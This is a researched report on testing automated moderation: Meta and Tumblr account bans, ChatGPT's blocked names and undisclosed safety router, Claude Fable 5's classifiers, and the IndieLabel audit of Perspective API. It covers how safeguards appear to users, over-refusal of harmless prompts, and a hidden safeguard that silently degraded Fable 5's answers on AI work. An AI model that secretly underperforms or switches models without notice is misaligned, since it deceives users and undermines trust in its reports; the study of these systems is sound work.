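Many people said Meta was also wrongly closing individual accounts. Brittany Watson, a Canadian who lost her Facebook account for nine days in May, started a petition. The BBC's *'There is a problem'* reports that it had more than 25,000 signatures about a week after Meta acknowledged the error with groups. Meta told the BBC it was not aware of a spike in mistaken account suspensions. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that by August more than 36,000 people had signed and more than 500 had contacted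 the BBC. Many said Meta had accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation.

Pooling cases had revealed a trigger on Discord, but it did not reveal one here. Discord users knew which picture they had posted just before the ban, whereas Meta did not tell the people in the BBC's August report which post had broken the rules. A 21-year-old Texan could only wonder whether the software had reacted to a photograph of her and a friend in bikini tops. Almost any two users can find something in common in years of posts, which makes it hard to tell what triggered their bans.

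The users' main accusation was that AI was both banning people and rejecting their appeals. Sam Tall, from Bournemouth, lost his appeal after two minutes and concluded that no human could have seen it. The speed is good evidence that nobody reviewed it carefully, but a hurried person could also have rejected it. In at least one case, a person seems to have repeated the software's mistake. A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his case and confirmed the ban. Instagram later restored his account and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about him.

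The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025) attributes both the group and account suspensions to a malfunction in Meta's AI, though Meta had acknowledged only a technical error affecting groups.

The best evidence of wrongful bans is that Meta frequently restored accounts after the BBC raised them with the company. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* describes a children's gym in California that got its accounts back only after the television station stepped in. Meta is unlikely to repeatedly restore the accounts of people it believes have exploited children just to avoid bad publicity. The reversals don't show how common the mistakes were, because people with strong cases are the most likely to approach a reporter, and reporters choose among them.

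The number of complaints doesn't show that anything had changed. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. If just 1% of those removals were mistakes, 6,350 people had good reason to complain, enough to fill a large forum even if nothing had malfunctioned. Meta's claim that there was no spike could therefore be true even if it had banned thousands of users by mistake.

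A user can also lose several accounts through one decision. When Meta suspended the personal Instagram account of Michelle DeMelo, who runs a digital marketing business, it also suspended all her linked pages. The gym's owner lost his business accounts, a personal account and an Instagram account for his dog. Counting each account as a separate error would count the same decision several times.

Users can more easily find out when the bans began. TechCentral.ie's *Instagram users complain of massive bans* dates the complaints to early June, but the BBC interviewed a Dutch shop owner whom Meta had banned in April. A forum could ask members for the dates on their ban notices and look for a week when the number of bans jumped. Complaint dates would be misleading because a news report can prompt people to complain about bans that are months old.

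### Meta's newer AI and the complaints of 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems had caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said people would keep "a key role" in appeals against account bans, which would still allow software to handle many of them.

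Large language models replaced roughly half of Meta's requests for human moderation in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Users who blamed AI in the summer of 2025 were therefore right that Meta was handing much of its reviewing to AI, though this doesn't show that AI decided their own cases.

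In July 2026 The New York Times described several people who had lost accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception, and a week after she appealed, it told her the decision was final. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never said which post was the problem. By then the petition had more than 60,000 signatures.

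In another case from the same report, hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. The software may have classified the material correctly and still led Meta to ban the wrong person. On a forum, her ban would look just like one caused by a classifier misreading a family photograph.

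In November, several unnamed Meta employees told The Guardian that the company was replacing too many reviewers with AI. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaint that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and often removed permitted posts. One employee had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that some moderation teams had at times shrunk by half or two-thirds, and that one employee said software can make mistakes on a greater scale because it works faster.

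These employees' accounts support users' suspicions better than more signatures would, because the employees had seen the system from the inside. But they gave no error rates, and one said that "thousands of levers and factors" affect how Meta ranks content, so even staff may be unable to explain a particular decision.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta replied in both July and November that, in its tests, the newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and finds 10% more actual violations. If these figures are right, they are good evidence that replacing a reviewer with the newer AI doesn't make the typical decision worse.

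They don't show how often either makes a mistake. A 13% reduction could mean that the error rate fell from 10% to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%. The total number of mistakes also depends on how many decisions the AI makes. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but Meta uses it for 15% more decisions, the total stays about the same (0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1). So the employees' warning about scale and Meta's test result can both be true.

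An average can also hide a serious problem in a small language. Suppose human reviewers are equally accurate in every language, and 95% of decisions concern widely spoken ones. If AI cuts mistakes by 20% in those languages but makes 2.2 times as many in the rest, the overall reduction is still 13%:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.87

Meta's statement refers to "enforcing against violating content", so it is unclear whether the tests covered decisions to close whole accounts. It is also unclear who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. If reviewers with the same habits also graded the tests, they could have marked mistakes they shared with the models as correct.

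The comparison with humans has little bearing on the bans that users had complained about. Meta's spokesman said older tools had banned all five accounts that The New York Times raised. If so, the five cases are not evidence against the newer AI, and its test results can't be used to defend those bans.

Publishing the tests would resolve much of this. Within days of the March announcement, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of Meta's Oversight Board, asked for this in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They wanted the public to see how the models performed across different cultures and conflict zones.

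### Rising counts of banned accounts

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Its monthly count rose more than sixfold. Meta may have closed far more accounts, but the group may also have become better known. If one affected owner in 100 contacted it in 2025 and six or seven in 100 did in 2026, its monthly count would have risen about as much with no change at Meta.

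The count also mixes takedowns with different causes, which look the same to an account's followers. The group reported that Instagram had restricted or suspended accounts supporting Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during the election runoff. Meta told The Guardian that it made most of the takedowns in Brazil to comply with court orders or electoral rules.

In November GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy group, launched a campaign with Repro Uncensored and the activist organisation All Out, accusing Meta of suspending LGBTQ accounts that had broken no rules. The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026) mentions two gay bars, in Orlando and Austin, that lost their accounts within about two weeks of each other. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* (2026) cites Repro Uncensored's count of more than fifty suspended LGBTQ accounts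 in one week and calls such suspensions disproportionate.

Fifty suspensions of apparently harmless accounts in a week are a good reason for Meta to investigate. They don't establish that Meta suspends LGBTQ accounts more often than others, because someone who runs a gay bar is much more likely to report a suspension to an LGBTQ campaign than someone who runs a garden centre.

### Tumblr's bans of March 2026

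On Wednesday 18 March 2026, an automated system on the blogging site Tumblr banned fewer than 200 accounts in one afternoon. Many users told The Verge that the bans had disproportionately affected trans women (Bonifield, 2026, *An automated moderation error left Tumblr users panicked*). Some suspected the bans were punishment for opposing a change to how Tumblr handled reposts, which the site had reversed the day before.

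Chenda Ngak, head of communications at Tumblr's owner, Automattic, said the system had wrongly flagged several users, "including, but not limited to, members of the trans community". The company disabled the system, restored those users' accounts and apologised. Ngak denied any connection with the dispute over reposts and said there was "no evidence" that trans users were disproportionately banned.

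Users had reason to suspect bias. In 2022 Tumblr settled with New York City's human rights commission over its 2018 ban on adult content, which had reportedly affected LGBTQ content disproportionately. The Verge reported that Tumblr had to review thousands of old cases and hire an expert to look for bias in its algorithms. But a previous owner imposed the 2018 ban, so its faults are weak evidence about the system that failed in March 2026.

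It's unclear from the statement Bonifield quotes whether Ngak's "no evidence" means that someone compared the rates and found no difference, or that Tumblr never compared them because it doesn't record which users are trans.

The complaints are hard to interpret because some groups speak up more readily than others. Suppose Tumblr wrongly banned 180 people, and 18 of them (10%) were trans women, who also made up 10% of its users. If 80% of these women complained publicly but only 10% of the others did, about 14 complaints would come from trans women and 16 from everyone else. Trans women would make up nearly half the complainants even though the system had wrongly banned both groups at the same rate.

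Tumblr's small total gave users an unusual chance to get around this problem. If they had collected ban notices from that afternoon and confirmed that 60 came from trans women, then trans women would have held at least 30% of the banned accounts, no matter how few other people complained. That would be strong evidence that the bans affected trans women disproportionately, unless they run nearly a third of Tumblr's active accounts. Bonifield's article doesn't include a count of bans among trans women. Even a clearly disproportionate effect would not prove that Tumblr had targeted anyone, since a spam filter might misclassify a group of friends who often repost one another as a network of bots.

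### Who holds the missing data

Automattic knows which accounts it banned and which bans it reversed, while users know their own identities. The same is true of Meta and its users. To compare the rates, an outside researcher could send an anonymous survey through Tumblr to every banned user and to a random sample of other active users whose accounts the system had checked.

| Question | What would answer it | Who has it |
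|---|---|---|
| Did wrongful bans occur? | Reversals and admissions of error | Users and the company |
| When did they begin? | The date of each ban | Users for their own bans, the company for all |
| What share of bans are wrong? | A fresh review of a random sample of all bans | The company |
| What caused them? | Records of which tool or person flagged the account and decided the case | The company |
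| Does one group suffer more? | The group's share of wrongful bans and of comparable accounts | The company has the accounts; users know their group |

Forum posts can't establish the error rate, however many there are, because a random sample has to include people who never complained. If independent reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 50 mistakes, they could estimate the error rate at about 5%, with a margin of error of one to two percentage points.

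*Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support*, by Watson's organisation People Over Platforms Worldwide, demands independent audits and figures for AI-triggered bans in each country. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on an account ban, drew more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who disputed or didn't understand their own bans. The Board upheld the ban but called on platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, broken down by rule, region and language. These figures would supply the missing total of disabled accounts but would not show how many bans were wrong, because the Board did not include the number of accounts that platforms later restore.

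Campaigners could make a rough comparison without Meta's help. They could list 1,000 gay bars with Instagram accounts and 1,000 other bars of similar size in the same cities, then check both lists every month. For example, 20 gay bars and five others might lose their accounts while still in business. A split that uneven would have only about a 0.4% chance of happening if both kinds of bar faced the same risk. Campaigners still wouldn't know the cause, which could be a biased classifier or hostile users who report gay bars more often.

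## Chatbot users test blocked names, refusals and model switching

Chatbot users can test a suspicion much more easily than people who have lost an account. They type a prompt, read the reply, change a word and try again, usually within a minute and at little or no cost. Interpreting the result is harder, because the same harmless prompt may fail once and succeed the next time, and a normal-looking answer may come from a different model than the one the user chose.

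### How each safeguard looks to the user

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies train their models to decline dangerous requests and add separate checks, so that one safeguard can catch what another misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth".

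| Safeguard | How it works | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | Training makes the model decline some requests | A reply explaining that it can't help, in wording that varies |
| Input classifier | A separate system judges the request before the model answers | A block before any of the answer appears |
| Output classifier | A separate system judges the answer as the model writes it | An answer that stops partway |
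| Fixed word block | Software looks for an exact name or phrase | The same error whenever the phrase appears |
| Switch to another model | Software passes the request to a different model | An ordinary answer, with or without a notice |
| Account-level flag | The company looks for patterns across many requests | A warning or lost access, or different results on two accounts |

Some of these are hard to tell apart. For example, either an output classifier or a word block could stop an answer partway. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of the user. Text that the user never typed can therefore cause a block, although users may assume that a classifier checks only their latest message.

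One safeguard may also have several stages, though the user sees only the final result. For Claude Opus 5, a related model, a small detector reads internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a request. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the detector passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates the input and output.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

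A fixed word block was the easiest of these safeguards to test. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, when users asked who he was, ChatGPT began to answer, but then an error message replaced the text: "I'm unable to produce a response."

Users soon found other names with the same effect. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* confirmed two of them in its own tests: Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, both law professors. The New York Times had cited both men's work in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which suggested that the lawsuit might be why their names were blocked. But according to a second report in the AI Incident Database, reporters tried the names of other authors cited in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT wrote them. It also wrote the name of Mark Walters, who had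 sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. OpenAI was therefore not blocking everyone cited in the lawsuit or everyone who had sued it, though a legal complaint could still have led it to block a particular name.

Many users suspected that the block protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it typed exactly "David Mayer". This suggests that a rule matching that exact string caused the block, because a classifier for privacy violations should have reacted to both versions of his name.

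Some users suggested that the model itself was malfunctioning, because older models had behaved erratically when given certain rare fragments of text. OpenAI's explanation supports a separate filter instead. The company first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said, "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and said it had fixed the problem. Users were right about the trigger, and those who suspected a filter were broadly right about the mechanism. But in its second statement, OpenAI addressed only "David Mayer" and did not explain how the tool had come to flag the name.

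Users had much less success working out why the name was blocked. De Rothschild told The Guardian that he had not asked OpenAI to remove his name and had never had contact with ChatGPT. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions two other theories: that someone had used European privacy law to have the name removed, or that OpenAI was blocking the alias of a Chechen member of Islamic State. Further prompts could not have settled the question, because a filter on a common name affects everyone who has it. One user who changed their own name to David Mayer in ChatGPT found that it would not acknowledge the new name.

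### How many tries a refusal needs

A fixed word block should give the same result every time. Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, however, so their replies to the same prompt can differ, and a model may occasionally refuse a prompt it usually answers.

If a chatbot refuses a harmless question about growing mushrooms one time in ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five tries produce no refusal. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal needs 29 tries, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. For a refusal rate *p*, the number of tries needed for that 95% chance is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

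| Refusal rate | Chance that five tries miss it | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

If 1,000 people each asked the mushroom question five times, about 410 would get at least one refusal and about 590 would get none. The two groups could then disagree about whether the chatbot refuses questions about mushrooms, even though everyone reported their results accurately.

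Showing that one wording causes more refusals than another takes still more work. Suppose the chatbot refuses the original question 10% of the time and a version with the word "spores" 30% of the time. A tester would need to try each version about 60 times to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Trying each version once and getting a refusal only for "spores" provides very little evidence that the word made a difference.

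These calculations also assume that the tries are independent. Repeating a prompt in the same chat breaks this assumption because earlier attempts become part of the input to the model and the classifiers. Anthropic warns that after a conversation moves from Fable 5 to another model, a user who switches back may trigger the same safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation. Ten repeats in one chat may therefore provide little more evidence than a single try, as with hourly view counts on TikTok. Starting a new chat each time helps, but the chatbot's memory or an account-level check can still connect the attempts.

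The system may also change before the tester has finished. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company updated GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 10 February 2026 and retired GPT-4o and several other models three days later. A classifier can change while the model keeps its name. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in its own apps, but the versions offered through some Amazon, Google and Microsoft services were to be updated later. For a time, two people who sent the same prompt to Fable 5 could have been testing different safeguards.

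### ChatGPT switches models in September 2025

When a chatbot switches models, the user gets an answer rather than an error, so they may not notice the switch. ChatGPT users were already alert to this. In August 2025 OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with a *router*, software that chooses which model handles a request. After complaints, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for some subscribers and said it had fixed buggy routing, according to Fortune (2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he could not confirm it.

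On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By late September, subscribers were complaining that ChatGPT was replacing the model they had chosen. *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, says that the screen still showed "GPT-4o" after the switch to GPT-5. Nield found in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened.

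On 27 September, a user on X published evidence from ChatGPT's telemetry (the technical data that accompanies each reply) of a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces that OpenAI had begun testing "a new safety routing system", which could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

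OpenAI had therefore announced the general plan but had not clearly told users when it switched models in their own conversations. Its description of the plan had also become broader. The Decoder points out that in early September OpenAI had presented the plan as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than all sensitive or emotional topics. The offer to name the model on request helps only users who already suspect a switch.

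### One user's audit of the switching

The most detailed user test came a day after the discovery. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using the telemetry to see which model had answered each one. Telemetry is much better evidence than a change in the chatbot's tone, because the same model can sound warm in one reply and cold in the next. Lex had selected GPT-5's automatic mode, so the data don't directly show that ChatGPT was also replacing GPT-4o, but Turley effectively confirmed this when he responded to complaints about GPT-4o.

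Lex mainly argued that the system reacted to ordinary affection as well as distress. One switched message read, "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot. This example shows that a switch did not require distress in the message itself, though something earlier in the conversation may have contributed.

Lex also compared two requests for a summary. ChatGPT answered "Distil that last reply for me" with the selected model, but switched models when Lex wrote, "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." Lex calls this an A/B test and treats it as proof that personal language caused the switch. The result is only suggestive, because the messages followed different replies and Lex reports each only once. The second message also added both praise and the chatbot's name, so either could have caused the switch.

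The report also concludes that *any* emotional or personal prompt triggers the system, and calls the evidence "irrefutable". But Lex classified only the prompts after which ChatGPT switched, and many of the others were probably personal too. Lex needed to classify all 48 prompts and compare how often ChatGPT switched for each kind, though the result would still describe only one person's conversations.

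A better test would have used four versions of the request: with praise, with the name, with both and with neither. Several users could have sent each version in 30 new chats, in random order and after the same earlier exchange, and recorded the model named in the telemetry. Nobody can run this test on the same system now, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Claude Fable 5 and the word "hello"

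Anthropic was more open about switching when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It said that separate classifiers would screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, would answer those requests instead, and Anthropic would tell the user each time. The company said the classifiers were deliberately cautious and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

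Users began complaining almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes reports from people who had been editing a security architect's résumé or working on a laboratory management system. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, who works on disease modelling at the Gates Foundation, reported a model switch at the start of nearly every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which he had typed only "hello!"

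Famulare's report is especially informative because the prompt was so short. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a software company's blog post, says that the same switch happened in six of his sessions in a row. If each session had an independent 5% chance of a switch, the chance of six in a row would be about 1 in 64 million. Something that stayed the same across his sessions almost certainly made a switch more likely.

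Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends automatically with every request, including general instructions and the names of connected tools. One of his tools had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name, which a biology classifier could plausibly associate with epidemiology. The general instructions alone are a less likely cause, because they should have affected a large share of Claude Code users. Anthropic says the checks cover everything the model reads, which also supports his explanation.

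It does not show that the tool name was responsible, since something else about his account could have had the same effect. Another user with no connection to disease research could have checked this by sending "hello!" in several new sessions, then connecting the same tool and repeating the test. If the switches began only after that user connected the tool, the account's history would be a much less likely cause.

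The "cancer" complaint is simpler to explain, because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Unutmaz had therefore identified a real trigger, but the flag did not mean the classifier was malfunctioning. To release the model sooner, Anthropic had accepted that the classifier would flag many harmless requests. It calls this a "safety margin", meaning that the classifier also catches requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones.

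Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that users later complained on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking many software development tasks. Neither the warning nor the complaints included a rate of wrongly flagged requests.

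### What Anthropic's percentages measure

Famulare's experience is consistent with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions. If everyone used the model equally often, and 4% of users had a switch in every session while the rest had one in 1% of sessions, the average would be just under 5%. The first group would reasonably consider Fable 5 unusable. The figure also includes sessions in which the classifier was right, so it is not a false positive rate.

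The rate also depends on what people ask. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. The test contains far more specialist science than most conversations, so this result is compatible with Anthropic's average too.

To reduce the number of flags, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier for its August 2026 biology update. In its tests, this cut biology-related switches by about 85%. The change mainly helped students and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Opus 5.

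Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, describes the 85% differently, as a drop in flags on *harmless* questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match if nearly all the biology requests the first classifier caught were harmless and elementary. That is possible, since it blocked almost everything in biology, but neither announcement gives a breakdown.

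According to the same announcement, Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. That change would reduce the number of flags even if the classifier made just as many mistakes on everything else, so the 60% does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

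Neither percentage shows how many of the remaining flags are mistakes. Anthropic could estimate this by having reviewers check a random sample of flagged requests, as Meta does with removed posts. Users can report individual mistakes through the feedback button, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards.

### A safeguard that gave no notice

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could hardly have found by testing. When it detected work on developing advanced AI models, it made Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the prompt, without switching models or telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in Fable 5's system card, a document about the model's capabilities and safeguards, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

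At a rate of 0.03%, a tester would need to send nearly 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering the safeguard. The only sign of it would be a somewhat worse answer, which could also be an ordinary mistake by the model. Comparing many answers about AI development with answers about other programming might reveal a gap in quality, but Fable 5 might just be worse at AI development. Developers could complain about the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in writing. One of them, Clay Merritt, wrote on X that Fable 5 "silently sabotages its answers when it detects AI/ML work". He was right that it gave no notice, but if Anthropic's estimate is correct, most AI work was unaffected.

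Within about two days, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". In a longer statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. It had believed a hidden safeguard could target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false positives.

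Under the new arrangement, users can see when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and developers who use Claude through its API also receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that this would cause more false positives until it improved the classifiers, because visible safeguards are easier to work around. In the short term, developers of AI models would probably be flagged by mistake more often, but they could see and report those mistakes.

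## Researchers give users a tool to audit a toxicity classifier

In 2019 one YouTube creator spent more than a month testing 15,296 words by hand. Few people who distrust a moderation system have that much time, and fewer know how to analyse the results. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) introduced IndieLabel, software that handles the laborious part. It lets someone without technical training compare her own opinions with a toxicity classifier's scores for thousands of comments.

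The researchers tried the tool on Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Publishers such as The New York Times and El País have used the scores to send comments to a human reviewer, label them or reject them automatically. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 papers that used or studied it. Its last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

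An audit with IndieLabel falls between an everyday audit and a crowdsourced one. The researchers choose the classifier and the set of comments, but the participants decide what to look for and what counts as a fault.

### From 20 labels to a report

*A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the procedure. A participant first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic, where her ratings best show what she considers toxic. A model then takes about 30 seconds to learn from her ratings and predicts how she would rate the other comments in the collection.

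The instructions that Lam, Gordon and colleagues published with the code, *IndieLabel*, require at least 40 ratings before the model can train. A later public version prompts users for 20.

The prediction method is collaborative filtering, which websites also use to recommend films. It needs each annotator's rating of each comment, not just the average rating. In this simplified example, 0 means "not at all toxic" and 4 means "extremely toxic".

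| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | New comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 0 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| Annotator A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Annotator B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The participant's ratings resemble annotator A's, so the model would predict that she would rate the new comment near 3. When there are many annotators, the model can combine the ratings of everyone whose opinions resemble hers.

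She then picks a topic to investigate. She can choose one of IndieLabel's groups of related comments, which have labels such as "idiot_dumb_stupid_dumber", or define her own topic. A chart shows where Perspective's scores differ from the ratings predicted for her. She reads the comments behind the chart, selects examples relevant to her suspicion, and explains in a report why Perspective was wrong about them. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

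Participants in the study did a fixed audit and then a free one on topics they chose. For part of the fixed audit, they used a model based on a group's ratings instead of their own.

### What the 17 participants found

The 17 participants, none of them technical specialists, independently found the same sorts of problems as earlier expert audits. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues write that experts already knew, for example, that Perspective rated a text as more toxic if it named a race or gender identity, or used expressions typical of African American English. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" had scored as toxic.

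Participants also raised problems that had received less attention. Perspective gave low toxicity scores to veiled hate, which spreads a stigma without an obvious insult. It gave high scores to slurs reclaimed by the people they once targeted, and to comments about sensitive subjects such as race or sexual assault.

It is less clear how new these findings were. Stanford HAI writes that nobody had flagged them before, but Lam and colleagues call veiled hate and reclaimed slurs "previously underreported". The more cautious wording is right about reclaimed slurs, because Hartmann and colleagues cite two papers from 2021 that had already described the problem. They also cite a 2025 expert audit which found that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate. The fact that experts also found both problems is good evidence that the participants had noticed real faults.

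The participants could see that Perspective mishandled reclaimed slurs, but not why. Perspective receives only the text, without information about who is speaking, to whom, or in what kind of forum, so a friendly greeting and an attack get the same score if the words are the same. A website would need a classifier that takes this context into account, because changing the threshold can't separate two messages with the same score.

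### When a disagreement is an error

IndieLabel sometimes mispredicts a participant's opinion, and even a low error rate can make most of the disagreements it shows her false. Suppose she would disagree with Perspective about 10% of 5,000 comments, and IndieLabel correctly predicts whether she would call a comment toxic 85% of the time. It would then show her 425 real disagreements (500 × 0.85) and 675 false ones (4,500 × 0.15), so about 61% of the disagreements she saw would be mistakes about her opinion. The same base-rate problem makes an accurate moderation system flag many innocent posts.

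She can correct a false disagreement by reading the comment and noticing that she agrees with Perspective. The individual examples in her report are therefore more reliable than the chart, which mostly counts comments she hasn't read. She would also miss 75 real disagreements unless she read comments that the tool showed as agreements.

The model's mistakes probably aren't spread evenly either. If few annotators share a participant's views, the model has little data for predicting her ratings, yet the tool is meant partly to uncover unusual views. And someone who rates 20 comments may not have seen any about, say, disability.

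The researchers report that 20 ratings were enough to train the model in their tests, and that a participant can improve it by rating more comments. This supports using the model to find promising examples. To claim that Perspective gets a whole topic wrong, the participant should also rate a random sample of comments from that topic without seeing Perspective's scores. If she disagreed with Perspective about 20 of 50 comments, she could report a disagreement rate of 40%, give or take 14 percentage points, without relying on the model's predictions.

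Even a correctly measured disagreement between a user and the classifier may be only a difference of opinion. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Adjusting the classifier to each person's views improved its accuracy by 86% on average. Much of Perspective's apparent error therefore came from applying one rating to people who disagreed about what was toxic. If 60 out of 100 readers consider a comment toxic, at least 40 will disagree with any decision about it.

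IndieLabel's participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others thought the word had no place in their community. No single rule can satisfy both groups. Lam told Stanford HAI that it was important to identify such differences. She wanted the reports to show developers more perspectives while leaving them to decide explicitly which ones their system should follow.

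This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a report from IndieLabel isn't enough to establish whether Perspective made a mistake. Agreement among participants who usually disagree would be stronger evidence. So would a conflict with the definition of toxicity published by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, although Jigsaw made that comparison difficult. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason. A user could therefore be right that a rude but harmless joke didn't meet the definition, even though the instructions allowed annotators to label it toxic.

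Seventeen people are enough to find common problems but too few to show how many users share a concern. If 10% of users would notice a particular fault, there is an 83% chance that at least one of 17 randomly chosen users would notice it (1 − 0.9¹⁷). But if five of the 17 noticed it, the share of all users who would notice it could be roughly 10% to 55%.

### How people decide where to look

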